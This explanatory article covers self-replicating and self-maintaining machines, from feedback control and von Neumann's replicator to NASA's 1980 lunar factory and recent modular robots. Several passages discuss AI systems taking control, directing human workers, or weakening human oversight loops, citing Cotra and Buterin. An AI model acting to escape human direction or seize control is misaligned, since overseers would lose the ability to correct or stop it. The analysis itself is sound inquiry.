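# Self-assembling and self-maintaining automated systems: whether machines could function without human direction

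## What would it mean for machines to function without human direction?

Self-assembling and self-maintaining automated systems are machines, factories and computer networks that do some of the work of building, running, repairing or copying themselves. Automation is a broader term for any machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do, whoever sets the task. Engineers have automated single tasks for centuries, but nobody has built a system that sustains itself entirely, without people to mine its materials, repair its motors or tell it what to make. Chemists, control engineers, roboticists and AI forecasters have each studied the possibility using different vocabulary, so the terms need clarifying.

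The phrase "without human direction" also tends to blur the difference between doing the work and directing it. Directing the work means deciding what it is for and being able to correct or stop it. A machine could do all of the labour while humans still fully directed it.

### Feedback control

Most machines that run unattended depend on feedback control, a loop of measuring, comparing and correcting. Take a home thermostat. Somebody sets it to 20 °C. A sensor measures the room, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setting to get the error:

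error = set temperature − measured temperature

If the room is half a degree too cold, the controller switches the boiler on. The room warms, the error shrinks, and the controller switches the boiler off when the room is half a degree too warm. The gap between the two switching points stops the boiler from clicking on and off every few seconds. Nobody has to predict how cold the night will be or know that a window is open, because the loop responds to the error whatever caused it.

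Steam engines had such a loop in the Watt governor, a pair of weights that spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. The philosopher Michael Wheeler uses the governor to explain that self-government in a machine can mean control over itself, or over some relevant aspect of its activity. The qualification matters because a machine may control one aspect and not others. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but it doesn't choose the setting or check its own sensor. If the sensor drifts until it reads two degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 °C will hold the room at 18 °C all winter.

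### A ladder of independence

A machine can do without people in more or fewer respects. Roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Running a fixed task. The thermostat belongs here.
2. Handling exceptions, the cases that fall outside the routine. A driverless taxi has to get round a double-parked van on a street where nobody scripted the manoeuvre. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee recalls that software from the taxi company Waymo already handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Forecasting the step from there to 99.99% turned out to be very hard.
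3. Repairing faults. When a disk fails in a storage array, the array can work out the missing data from the surviving disks and write it to a spare.
4. Replacing worn parts. A computer-controlled milling machine can put a worn cutting tool back in a rack and pick up a fresh one. It can't do the same for its bearings or its motor, and a worker fills the rack, so this rung is only partly occupied.
5. Building more capacity. This rung is empty for hardware: no factory builds a second factory without people. Cloud software can start extra copies of itself when traffic rises, but it does so on servers that people made and installed.
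6. Choosing goals. No machine clearly belongs here either.

It could be disputed that the top rung is empty, because AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, choose their own intermediate steps and sometimes do things nobody wanted. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) still calls present AI "by no means autonomous". She writes that the underlying model comes from human culture, that its guardrails come from human design and training, and that unintended consequences arise as AI pursues the priorities it was designed to have. That seems right about where the goals come from, but it settles less about control, since a machine could get its goals from people and still pursue them in ways people could not correct.

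Engineers have long disputed ladders of this kind. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supports a US Defense Science Board task force that told the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy. It argues partly that no single level can describe a real mission, because many functions run at once and each divides the work differently between people and machines. It adds that the levels don't come in a consistent order. The milling machine, for example, changes its own worn tools, but a jammed workpiece that any apprentice could free may stop it until morning. The ladder works better as a checklist of jobs than as a series of stages that every machine must pass through.

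A machine's degree of autonomy also depends on its setting. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a thermostat designed for a house would fail as an outdoor sensor in the Antarctic winter. A claim that a machine "runs by itself" therefore means very little without the task, the place and the length of time.

### Assembling, maintaining and copying

Self-assembly, self-maintenance and self-replication can occur separately in machines and in natural objects simpler than cells. People often conflate them, probably because living cells do all three.

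In *Self-assembly at all scales* (2002), the chemists Whitesides and Grzybowski define self-assembly as "the autonomous organization of components into patterns or structures without human intervention". Their examples range from crystals to weather systems. For machines, a narrower definition is more useful, in which parts join into a working structure without an outside builder placing them. As salt water evaporates, dissolved ions settle into a regular lattice without a builder, although the resulting crystal is not a working structure. If the dry crystal is chipped, it does not repair itself.

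Self-maintenance means that a system finds and repairs its own faults and replaces its worn parts. The storage array does some of this, although technicians assembled it and it will never produce another array. A mule does much more, healing its own wounds for decades, although it almost never leaves offspring.

Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself. A computer worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, does this very fast. But an ordinary worm can't repair its own corrupted code, and it doesn't assemble itself from separate parts. It also copies only instructions, and relies on factories to make the computers and power stations to run them. The worm therefore has almost no closure, which is the share of a system's materials, parts, energy and information that it makes or gathers for itself.

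An industry that copied itself would not need self-assembly, because robots could bolt the new plant together much as builders do now, but it would need maintenance. If each machine builds *b* copies of itself a year and lasts *L* years on average, it produces *b* × *L* copies in its lifetime, and the population grows only if that product is greater than one. A machine that takes five years to build a copy (*b* = 0.2) and wears out after four produces 0.8 copies on average, so the population eventually dies out. If repairs extend its life to ten years, it produces two copies and the population grows.

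### Labour and direction

A dark factory, also called a lights-out factory, produces for some period with no workers on the floor, but all of its direction still comes from people. The owner can order ten thousand pumps, change the order to valves the next morning, and cut the power at any time.

Cotra and Lee discuss the reverse arrangement, a society in which people do much of the labour but an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and tells them exactly what to do through cameras and earpieces that they wear. Lee hopes that people would never put up with this, but he thinks it would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people can at a reasonable cost.

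Couriers and drivers who get each job from an app already work under a mild form of machine direction. Software gives them their orders, but managers at the company that owns the app set the software's goals and can change them. Human direction has moved away from the people who do the work, which is easy to mistake for its absence.

Bradshaw and colleagues find the same split in the word "autonomy", which can mean self-sufficiency, the ability of a thing to take care of itself, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have either without the other. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have cost so much, and a large team of engineers managed them move by move. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, when people let a machine act freely in a situation beyond its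 competence.

Direction also comes in degrees, and feedback control helps to explain why. The people in charge of a machine form a second loop around it by watching what it does, comparing that with what they want, and stepping in. The loop weakens as they check less often. Someone who checks an AI agent every hour can catch an error that could grow for a month if they checked only monthly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related complaint in February 2026. Replying to a developer who had described a new AI agent, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his post.

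Frequent checks on a machine aren't enough if it gives operators no signals from which to predict what it will do next. Bradshaw and colleagues call such machines "strong silent automation", a phrase they borrow from their co-author David Woods. Even with a stop button, the operator of such a machine has to guess when to press it.

### Two tests for doing without people

Both of the best-known recent attempts to define complete independence begin by imagining that everybody is gone.

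Buterin proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In a post on X that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and Coinlive reproduced, he wrote in effect that an AI counts as AGI if, once loaded into a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans suddenly disappeared. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure. He wanted to capture the point at which AI stops being a tool that people must keep instructing and becomes something closer to a living thing that can look after itself.

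He defined superintelligence separately, as the point at which human involvement no longer improves the result, as has happened in board games. The distinction is useful because a machine can be better than people at a task and still depend on them. A chess program gains nothing from human advice about its next move, but it would soon stop running without people to maintain its power supply.

Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a stricter version in *Self-sufficient AI* in January 2026. She considers the term AGI too vague to forecast with and instead proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. This population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, "the AIs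 could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

The definition is hard to meet. Just to stay powered, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around the chips. Making more copies might at first need only better software, such as smaller models that fit more copies onto the same hardware. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short, which would require new science. She says today's AI systems can't do this, but thinks it more likely than not that some will within ten years.

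Her definition covers the part of the checklist above that runs from performing fixed tasks to building more capacity, but it doesn't mention who chooses the goals. An AI population could meet it while people were still alive and giving orders, because it concerns only what would happen if those people vanished. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control while they still depended on people for key physical work. So her milestone measures the need for human labour, and the loss of human direction could come before it, after it or not at all.

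Cotra's definition also depends on what is actually in place when humans disappear, whereas Buterin gives the AI a robot body in his thought experiment and asks whether it is capable enough to carry on. Suppose AI could run every stage of its own production, but human crews still built and maintained the power stations. If everyone then died, the AI systems would know how to do the crews' work but would have few robots to do it with. They would have to build the robots and get them into position before the grid failed. Cotra allows that they might find an ingenious way around this, but they might also run out of time. The AI systems would be capable enough, but they would not be a self-sufficient population because too few robots had been deployed.

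She regards this as a strength of the definition, because she doesn't expect the gap to last. She argues that once AI can do every job in its own supply chain, AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to let it do so, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can try to take over that stage itself.

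Lee's experience suggests otherwise. Six years before their conversation, he wrote about the small wheeled robots that the company Starship uses to deliver lunches at George Mason University. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He isn't certain why, but suspects a mix of poor reliability, repairs, the human labour of upkeep and thin margins.

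Lunch delivery is a debatable guide to the AI industry, because chip plants can't keep up with demand and there is far more money to be made from expanding them. The comparison seems stronger for the mines, cables and spare-part makers further up the supply chain, where AI would depend on people just as much but the incentive to automate any one job is weaker.

The milestone may not arrive on an identifiable day. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, AI does most of the research, and people still do odd jobs, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, count how many people the current AI population needs, and track how that number changes.

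## Can a machine build a copy of itself, and what would it need?

In the 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to build another machine no simpler than itself. Many people have believed the opposite because of examples such as car plants, which make cars that can't make car plants in turn. If they were right, a line of machines building machines would get cruder with every generation. After von Neumann's work, engineers worked out what a real factory would need to copy itself, and how much of each copy would still have to come from outside.

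### Von Neumann's argument

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1951) described an objection to machines copying themselves, roughly as follows. If machine A can build machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read and carry out that description, so A ought to be more complicated than B. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and complexity even increases over long stretches of evolution.

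There is also the threat of an infinite regress. A machine that builds itself from a description has to carry that description around. The description is then part of the machine, so a full description of the machine has to describe the description too. If the rest of the machine takes *d* symbols to describe, the length *L* of the full description has to satisfy

*L* = *d* + *L*

and no finite *L* does.

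Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir of floating parts of about a dozen basic kinds. The machine has three units. The constructor, A, can build any machine made from those parts by reading its description. The copier, B, can duplicate any description. The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order.

Call the three units together D. D can't do anything yet because it has no description to work from. So write a description of D, and of nothing else, and insert it into D. The machine then copies itself in three steps:

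1. The controller sets the constructor to work on the description. The constructor builds a second D, with an empty slot where a description would go.
2. The controller has the copier duplicate the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine.

The new machine consists of D with a description of D inside it, exactly like its parent, so it can do the same again.

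The regress disappears because the machine uses the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to describe itself, and its length is just *d*. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

The scheme also resolves the first objection. A constructor can build something larger and more complicated than itself because the description supplies the extra complexity, and a more complicated product has a longer description. Von Neumann thought that machines needed some minimum level of complexity to build their equals or better, and that machines below it could build only simpler ones.

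He added a variation that matters for industry. If the description covers D plus another device, F, the machine will copy itself and also make an F each time. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls such a machine a maker-replicator and traces the concept to von Neumann. He was more interested in evolution. A random change to the F part of the description produces a machine that still reproduces but makes something different, and its descendants inherit the change. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he regarded self-copying alone as trivial, since crystals do it.

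### The version on a grid

The reservoir argument is informal, and von Neumann wanted something that would convince a determined sceptic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all follow the same rule. In von Neumann's grid, each square is in one of 29 states, and at each time step it updates according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Nearly all the squares start blank, and a "machine" is a pattern of active squares.

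The machine builds by extending an arm, a path of active squares, into a blank region. It converts blank squares at the arm's tip into the states its memory specifies. Von Neumann showed that one such machine could build any dormant pattern, including a dormant version of itself. The parent then copies its memory into the offspring, switches it on and withdraws the arm.

John von Neumann died before finishing his manuscript on self-reproducing machines. Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working version of von Neumann's machine in 1995, using a grid with 32 possible states per square, slightly more than in the original design. The body of Pesavento's machine occupies 6,329 squares and its description 145,315, about 23 times as many. Making one copy takes 63 billion time steps.

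So it is a theorem that self-replication involves no logical contradiction, but how far the theorem carries over to real machinery is less clear. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists several ways in which the grid is easier to work in than the physical world. A machine moves an object by erasing it in one place and rewriting it in another, and all the squares change at the same instant, however far apart they are. But a machine can't inspect an unfamiliar square to find out its state, which severely limits its ability to repair itself or another machine. It has to assume that the squares it builds on are blank. In the terms used earlier, the grid machine has self-replication with almost no self-maintenance.

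Nothing in the grid ever breaks either, but von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, conceded that "in no practical way can we imagine an automaton which is really reliable". If a machine needs a million steps to build a copy and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. Von Neumann thought designers could not eliminate failures but could keep most of them from being fatal.

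### Where the parts come from

Both versions also assume a generous supply of parts. The reservoir already contains finished components, and every blank square in the grid is material that the machine can switch to any of the other states.

Freitas and Gilbreath use a deliberately silly example to show how little a machine might have to do to copy itself. In a row of identical industrial robots, every robot but the first is missing one fuse and is otherwise complete. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In some sense the robot has reproduced, but practically all of the manufacturing happened somewhere else. At the other extreme would be a machine that could build itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms. Real replicators fall somewhere between the two, and so do people, since a human body relies heavily on an orderly planet.

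More recent models still make this assumption. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) designed a set of small machines that sort, copy and build, and simulated them on a computer. They carry out von Neumann's scheme with moving blocks. One group of machines duplicates a coded tape, and another reads the tape, picks the right block for each code and glues the blocks together. The simulation has no gravity or friction, the glued structures never break, and there is an essentially unlimited supply of five types of block. Some of those blocks can expand and push, and others can glue their neighbours together, so they are already small machines when supplied.

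An engineer can't assume a supply of ready-made parts, so must work out how close a design comes to full closure, which means that nothing is brought in from outside.

### The lunar factory

Most later discussion of closure goes back to a few weeks of work in California in the summer of 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the history to a NASA workshop in June 1979. A group there considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of machinery. An ordinary plant of that size would take 6,000 years, but less than 20 if it first made copies of itself. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, took up the idea in a speech that September, and the agency paid for a summer study on automation the following year.

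The study's leaders preferred to avoid full self-replication, which was controversial. Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that somebody work on it. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, formed a separate team.

The best-known design from that team is a "seed" of 100 tonnes that unpacks into a circular factory 120 metres across. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for its parts:

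| Subsystem | What it does | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Tell mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Five paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil, and bury waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separates the soil into minerals and extracts elements with acid | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts parts and finishes them with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
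| Assembly plant | Stores, assembles and inspects parts, and repairs machines | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Schedules and supervises everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Roofs the factory with solar cells | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

After landing, robots put up a temporary solar array, choose the exact site, set out three beacons and level the ground. Paving and unpacking take a year. From then on the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year, which it can use to grow outwards or to build a second seed.

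The team chose the two headline figures, 100 tonnes and one year, rather than deriving them from the design. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and Frosch had used the figure in public. It was also within the range of existing estimates, which ran from 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves and reached 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. The range given by the component estimates includes 100 tonnes, but the chemical plant's mass alone is uncertain by a factor of five. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

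The growth figures also need careful reading. If every factory builds one copy of itself a year, with nothing built in the first year, the time *T* needed to reach *N* factories is

*T* = 1 + log₂ *N*

After ten years there are 512 factories with a combined output of 51,200 tonnes a year. The study's more famous claim, about a million tonnes a year after ten years, uses a different formula:

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

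Here all the existing factories work together on the next copy, so two factories finish it in half a year and three in a third of a year. This gives 12,367 factories after ten years. But by then more than 12,000 factories, covering some 140 square kilometres of the Moon, would have to share the work on a single copy and finish it in about 43 minutes, so it seems safer to treat the million tonnes as an upper limit. The team counted the ten working years as 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop for the two-week lunar night.

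In Von Tiesenhausen's more restrained design for the same study, each factory builds three copies, then switches to making useful products. The plan ends copying after three generations, when there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

### Materials, parts, energy and information

The team planned to approach closure gradually. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could. Next, the robot would make other useful things from ready-made parts. It would then receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts and the machines that produce them. Finally, it would receive only soil and rock. The team expected each of the last two stages to be much harder than the stages before it.

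**Materials.** The measure here is how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element. For an element *n*,

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

where *O*ₙ is the element's share of the finished product, *I*ₙ its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93 throughout. Soil on the Moon's dark plains is 6.8% aluminium. A product that is 10% aluminium therefore needs 0.10 / (0.93 × 0.068), or about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper is far scarcer, at 14.4 parts per million, so a product that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram.

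The amount of soil a factory must process therefore depends heavily on which elements it uses. The lunar design uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt and needs only 18 elements. The team calculated that 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory would supply them all, or 4,500 tonnes for each copy. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram, or nearly 300,000 tonnes for each copy.

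In every case, the last few per cent required the most soil. The first 90% of the materials took between 2 and 14 kg of soil per kilogram, while complete closure took tens to thousands of kilograms. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth. The figure of 45 is a best case, because it holds only if the plant can extract all the elements in turn from the same batch of soil. If each element needed a fresh batch, the factory would need to dig up the sum of the separate amounts.

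A machine that copies itself needs the right components as well as the right chemical elements. Making a new kind of part may require a new machine, which contains further new kinds of part, and so on. Let *r* be the average number of new kinds that each kind adds to the list. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If *r* is less than 1, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 1,000 / (1 − *r*), which is 2,000 when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *r* is 0.9.

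Von Tiesenhausen argued that the list must be finite, since all the machines in existence contain a finite number of kinds of part, but a finite list could still be too large to land on the Moon. Earth's industry as a whole makes all its own machines with the help of billions of people, and Freitas and Gilbreath admit that nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do the same. The factory would at least only have to be able to build what it contains, rather than any machine at all, as in von Neumann's design. A critic whom Freitas and Merkle quote calls that broader ability "absurdly overkill" for self-replication.

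**Energy.** The seed needs between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, nominally 1.7. A canopy over a disc 120 metres across would catch about 15 megawatts of sunlight with the Sun overhead. At 15% efficiency, which the team assumed for its other design, that gives 2.3 megawatts of electricity. This is enough for the nominal figure but far too little for the high one, so energy closure depends heavily on how much power the chemical plant needs.

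**Information.** The team estimated that a description of the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was a lot of storage in 1980 but now fits on a cheap memory stick. The factory would also need software that could handle unforeseen problems, such as a cracked mould or a jammed conveyor. This software would probably be harder to provide than the storage, and the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard it would be to write.

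Workers on Earth could fill the gap by operating the robots remotely, or by supervising a computer that handled routine work. The factory would then copy its own hardware while people did part of the thinking. Even the fully automatic version was supposed to be reprogrammable from Earth, so the team was trying to eliminate human labour on the Moon while keeping human direction.

### What a missing 4% does

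A nearly closed factory still has to import some parts, which engineers call vitamin parts. The usual estimate is 4–10% of mass, but it comes from earlier studies of space factories that made products and did not copy themselves. It can illustrate how much a replicating factory might import, but it is not a finding about the NASA design.

If *c* is the share of its own mass that a factory makes and *m* is its total mass, then

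imports per copy = (1 − *c*) × *m*

A 100-tonne factory that can make 96% of a copy's mass has to import the other 4 tonnes. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports. That is about 41 times the mass of the first factory, and about half of it goes into the last doubling. Imports grow as fast as the number of factories, so their suppliers have to grow at the same rate.

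Suppose instead that rockets can land at most 100 tonnes a year. The factories could in principle finish their ten doublings in ten years, but the imports would take 41 years to arrive. Once any stockpile ran out, growth would slow from doubling to a constant 25 factories a year, however many the Moon already had.

Wear makes the limit stricter. If the imported parts last ten years, each factory needs 0.4 tonnes of replacements a year to keep running. At 250 factories, replacements use up the whole 100 tonnes and growth stops.

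A factory with 96% closure could still be well worth supplying from Earth, since each tonne of imports yields 25 tonnes of factory. But it would fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, because if everybody died, it could keep copying itself only until it used up the last delivery.

Freitas and Gilbreath's examples of vitamin parts are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all of them light and hard to make. Electronics are the most obvious candidate for import. Silicon makes up about a fifth of lunar soil, but chips also need extremely pure materials, very fine patterns and a long series of specialised machines, many of them full of parts that nothing else in the factory uses. In the parts calculation, a chip plant pushes *r* towards 1. Finished chips weigh very little, so as long as rockets are flying, it makes sense to make the chips on Earth and ship them.

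The NASA team intended to make electronics on the Moon eventually, and Zachary wrote a separate feasibility study on it. The mass estimates list a 3-tonne electronics plant in brackets, but the low total of 63.1 tonnes adds up only if the plant is left out. Measuring closure by mass makes this kind of omission look minor. A factory that makes everything except its control chips might be 99.9% closed by mass but still couldn't produce a working copy by itself.

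### After 1982

Frosch left NASA when the US presidency changed hands in 1981, and the agency's new leadership did not fund the team's plan. Freitas and Merkle also describe a Japanese proposal, reported in 1994, for robots to build an entire lunar station by 2024. A rover would survey possible sites, pilot plants would make oxygen, food and energy, and the full station would follow. This proposal avoided the hardest part of the 1980 design because the robots did not have to build more robots, but no station had been built by the end of 2024.

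Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division at the Stanford Research Institute, made a suggestion that may have been more useful. Commenting on the lunar factory in 1981, he pointed out that early lathes made parts for better lathes, which made parts for still better ones. A modular robot system could start simple and grow in the same way. He tried to get the US National Science Foundation to fund research on replicating robots, but it declined.

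In Rosen's approach, closure would rise as the system grew, so each new factory would need fewer imports. Suppose the first copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and the amount needed per copy halves every time the number of factories doubles. Each doubling then needs 4 tonnes in total, so ten doublings need 40 tonnes, compared with 4,092 if every copy needed 4 tonnes. But by the tenth doubling each new factory would get only about 8 kg of imports, so the factories would probably have had to start making their own chips by then.

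## What have machines that assemble, repair or copy themselves done so far?

Laboratory experiments have stayed close to the first stage of the NASA team's plan, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts. One robot did this in two and a half minutes, and another has replaced a failed part with a working one. The significance of these results depends on what people did in each experiment. People always made the most complicated parts, and they often steered the robot as well.

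### Printing parts for people to assemble

RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic and can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. By the usual estimate, these make up about half of the printer's parts, not counting fasteners. People buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, then assemble the new printer by hand.

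The estimate overstates what the printer can do because it counts a plastic bracket and a circuit board as one part each. Still, RepRap turns a simple material into components, while the robots in the rest of this section can join parts but can't make them.

### Robots with a person steering

In 2025 a group at Columbia University demonstrated robots that grow by picking up more of their own building blocks. The block, which Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, call a Truss Link, is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end lets it join other bars at almost any angle. One bar alone can only crawl forwards and backwards, but seven of them went through these stages:

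1. Six loose bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a flat, diamond-like shape with a tail.
2. The flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
3. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a gentle downhill slope.

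The filmed sequences of these stages last about two, four and five minutes. In all the physical experiments, an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, either with individual commands or by starting prewritten movements. The group's definition of "robot metabolism" allows this because it restricts physical help and supplies but not steering. Active physical help can come only from robots made of the same components, and the only supplies allowed are energy and robot parts. The layout of the course also helped the robots, since the group had used simulations to choose where to put the ledge and the obstacle.

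Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, tested how far the bars might get without an operator by running 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands. The flat shape with the tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, since the physical bars can form it, and so the bars could "grow" even by acting randomly. That may be true, but it could take a very long time. No successes in 2,000 runs suggests a chance of at most about 0.15% per run (the 95% upper limit, estimated as 3 divided by the number of runs). Even at that limit, one tetrahedron would take about 667 runs on average, or nine days of continuous random movement.

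The same group also tested repair. Three kinds of robot crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, a low drop meant to break the connections between bars without damaging the bars. The operator then tried to reassemble the robots. Several attempts failed, some because the bars had rolled away. In successful attempts, a three-pointed star took about three minutes to recover its shape, and the larger shape with the tail took more than four.

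In a harder test, a tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It latched on to a spare bar, dropped the "dead" one, toppled twice to get into position, and picked up the spare. It was walking with the new stick after just over six minutes.

*Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) divides self-repair into detecting the failed module, ejecting it and replacing it. The Columbia robot ejected and replaced a bar, but the demonstration did not really test detection. Each bar is programmed to shrink and let go when its battery runs low, whereas in the filmed test the bar let go on cue. The survey also describes earlier work on a robot called Crystalline, whose designers simulated how working modules could push a dead one out through the robot's body but left open how the robot would detect which module had died.

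The Columbia robots also had faults that they couldn't repair. Connectors and motor shafts sometimes worked loose after repeated use, and the robots could only exchange whole bars, so they couldn't tighten a shaft. A robot could in principle discard the faulty bar, but somebody would then have to supply another.

One robot could make it easier to build the next. A finished tetrahedral robot stood on a platform, reached down through a gap with its walking stick and lifted a flat assembly by one corner, so that the loose bars underneath could close into a second tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes. The lifting robot had to brace its stick against the edge of the gap because two magnetic connectors come apart at about 13.7 newtons, less than the weight of six bars, which is about 16.5 newtons.

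A more recent robot from the same laboratory makes a separate copy of itself instead of growing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, designed a module with two hinged triangular segments, and built a three-module robot called a "trilobite" and a five-module "seal". The seal copies itself as follows:

1. An operator watches the seal and steers it towards a loose module by choosing forward steps, left turns and right turns. Magnets join the two on contact.
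2. The operator repeats this until the seal is towing five new modules, all lying flat.
3. The new modules fold up into a second seal, still attached to the first.
4. A preprogrammed set of movements pulls the two apart, and the operator drives the copy through a few turns to show that it works.

The trilobite did the same with three new modules. Each robot succeeded once, which shows that the hardware can do the job but doesn't give a success rate. The operator judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy, the test the NASA team had planned for its first robot.

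### Copying without a driver

An older robot did more on its own. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005), published in *Nature*, describes robots made of cubes that build copies of themselves without anyone steering them. Hod Lipson, who leads the Columbia laboratory, was at Cornell University when his group published the work. Each cube is about 10 centimetres across and is cut diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other. It contains a motor, electromagnets for gripping other cubes, and a microprocessor that stores the copying instructions.

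One robot that copies itself is a tower of four cubes. It bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then picks up a new cube from a feeding point and puts it on top of the first. It keeps adding cubes this way, but it can't reach over a tower as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy bends to help with its own construction. The process takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

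During that time the experimenters only had to refill two feeding points, with four new cubes for each copy. The cubes drew power from contacts in the table. The group had worked out the sequence of moves in advance, so the robot followed a fixed routine without planning. The group later built two physical versions that each reproduced for two generations.

Lipson's group then tried to automate the design. According to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), a PhysOrg feature, they used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate designs and keeps the best over many rounds. It searched first for a flat robot with a suitable shape, then for a series of moves that would let that robot copy itself. It found three that worked, but designing the moves for three-dimensional robots was still very difficult. Adding cubes to a real tower also causes mechanical problems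 because the tower must bend without toppling.

It may seem odd that a robot from 2005 could run by itself when one from 2026 needs a driver. The cube robot had an easier environment, because every new cube was waiting in a known place. The seal's modules lay scattered around it. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, measures this kind of difficulty by the entropy of the parts, a number that rises with their disorder:

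*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that a part starts out in arrangement *i*. If there are *N* equally likely arrangements, *H* is log₂ *N*. A cube can sit in a square slot in 24 ways, so a cube that arrives in a random orientation has about 4.6 bits of disorder from orientation alone, while one that always arrives in the same orientation has none. Symmetrical parts are easier to assemble. A seal module works equally well either way round, so the robot has half as many orientations to handle, which lowers *H* by one bit per module.

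In both experiments, people helped the robots reach their parts. At Cornell they put the cubes where the robot expected them, and at Columbia the operator looked for the modules and steered towards them. Without this help, a robot would need to find the parts and correct its own mistakes. Neither group has yet demonstrated such a robot.

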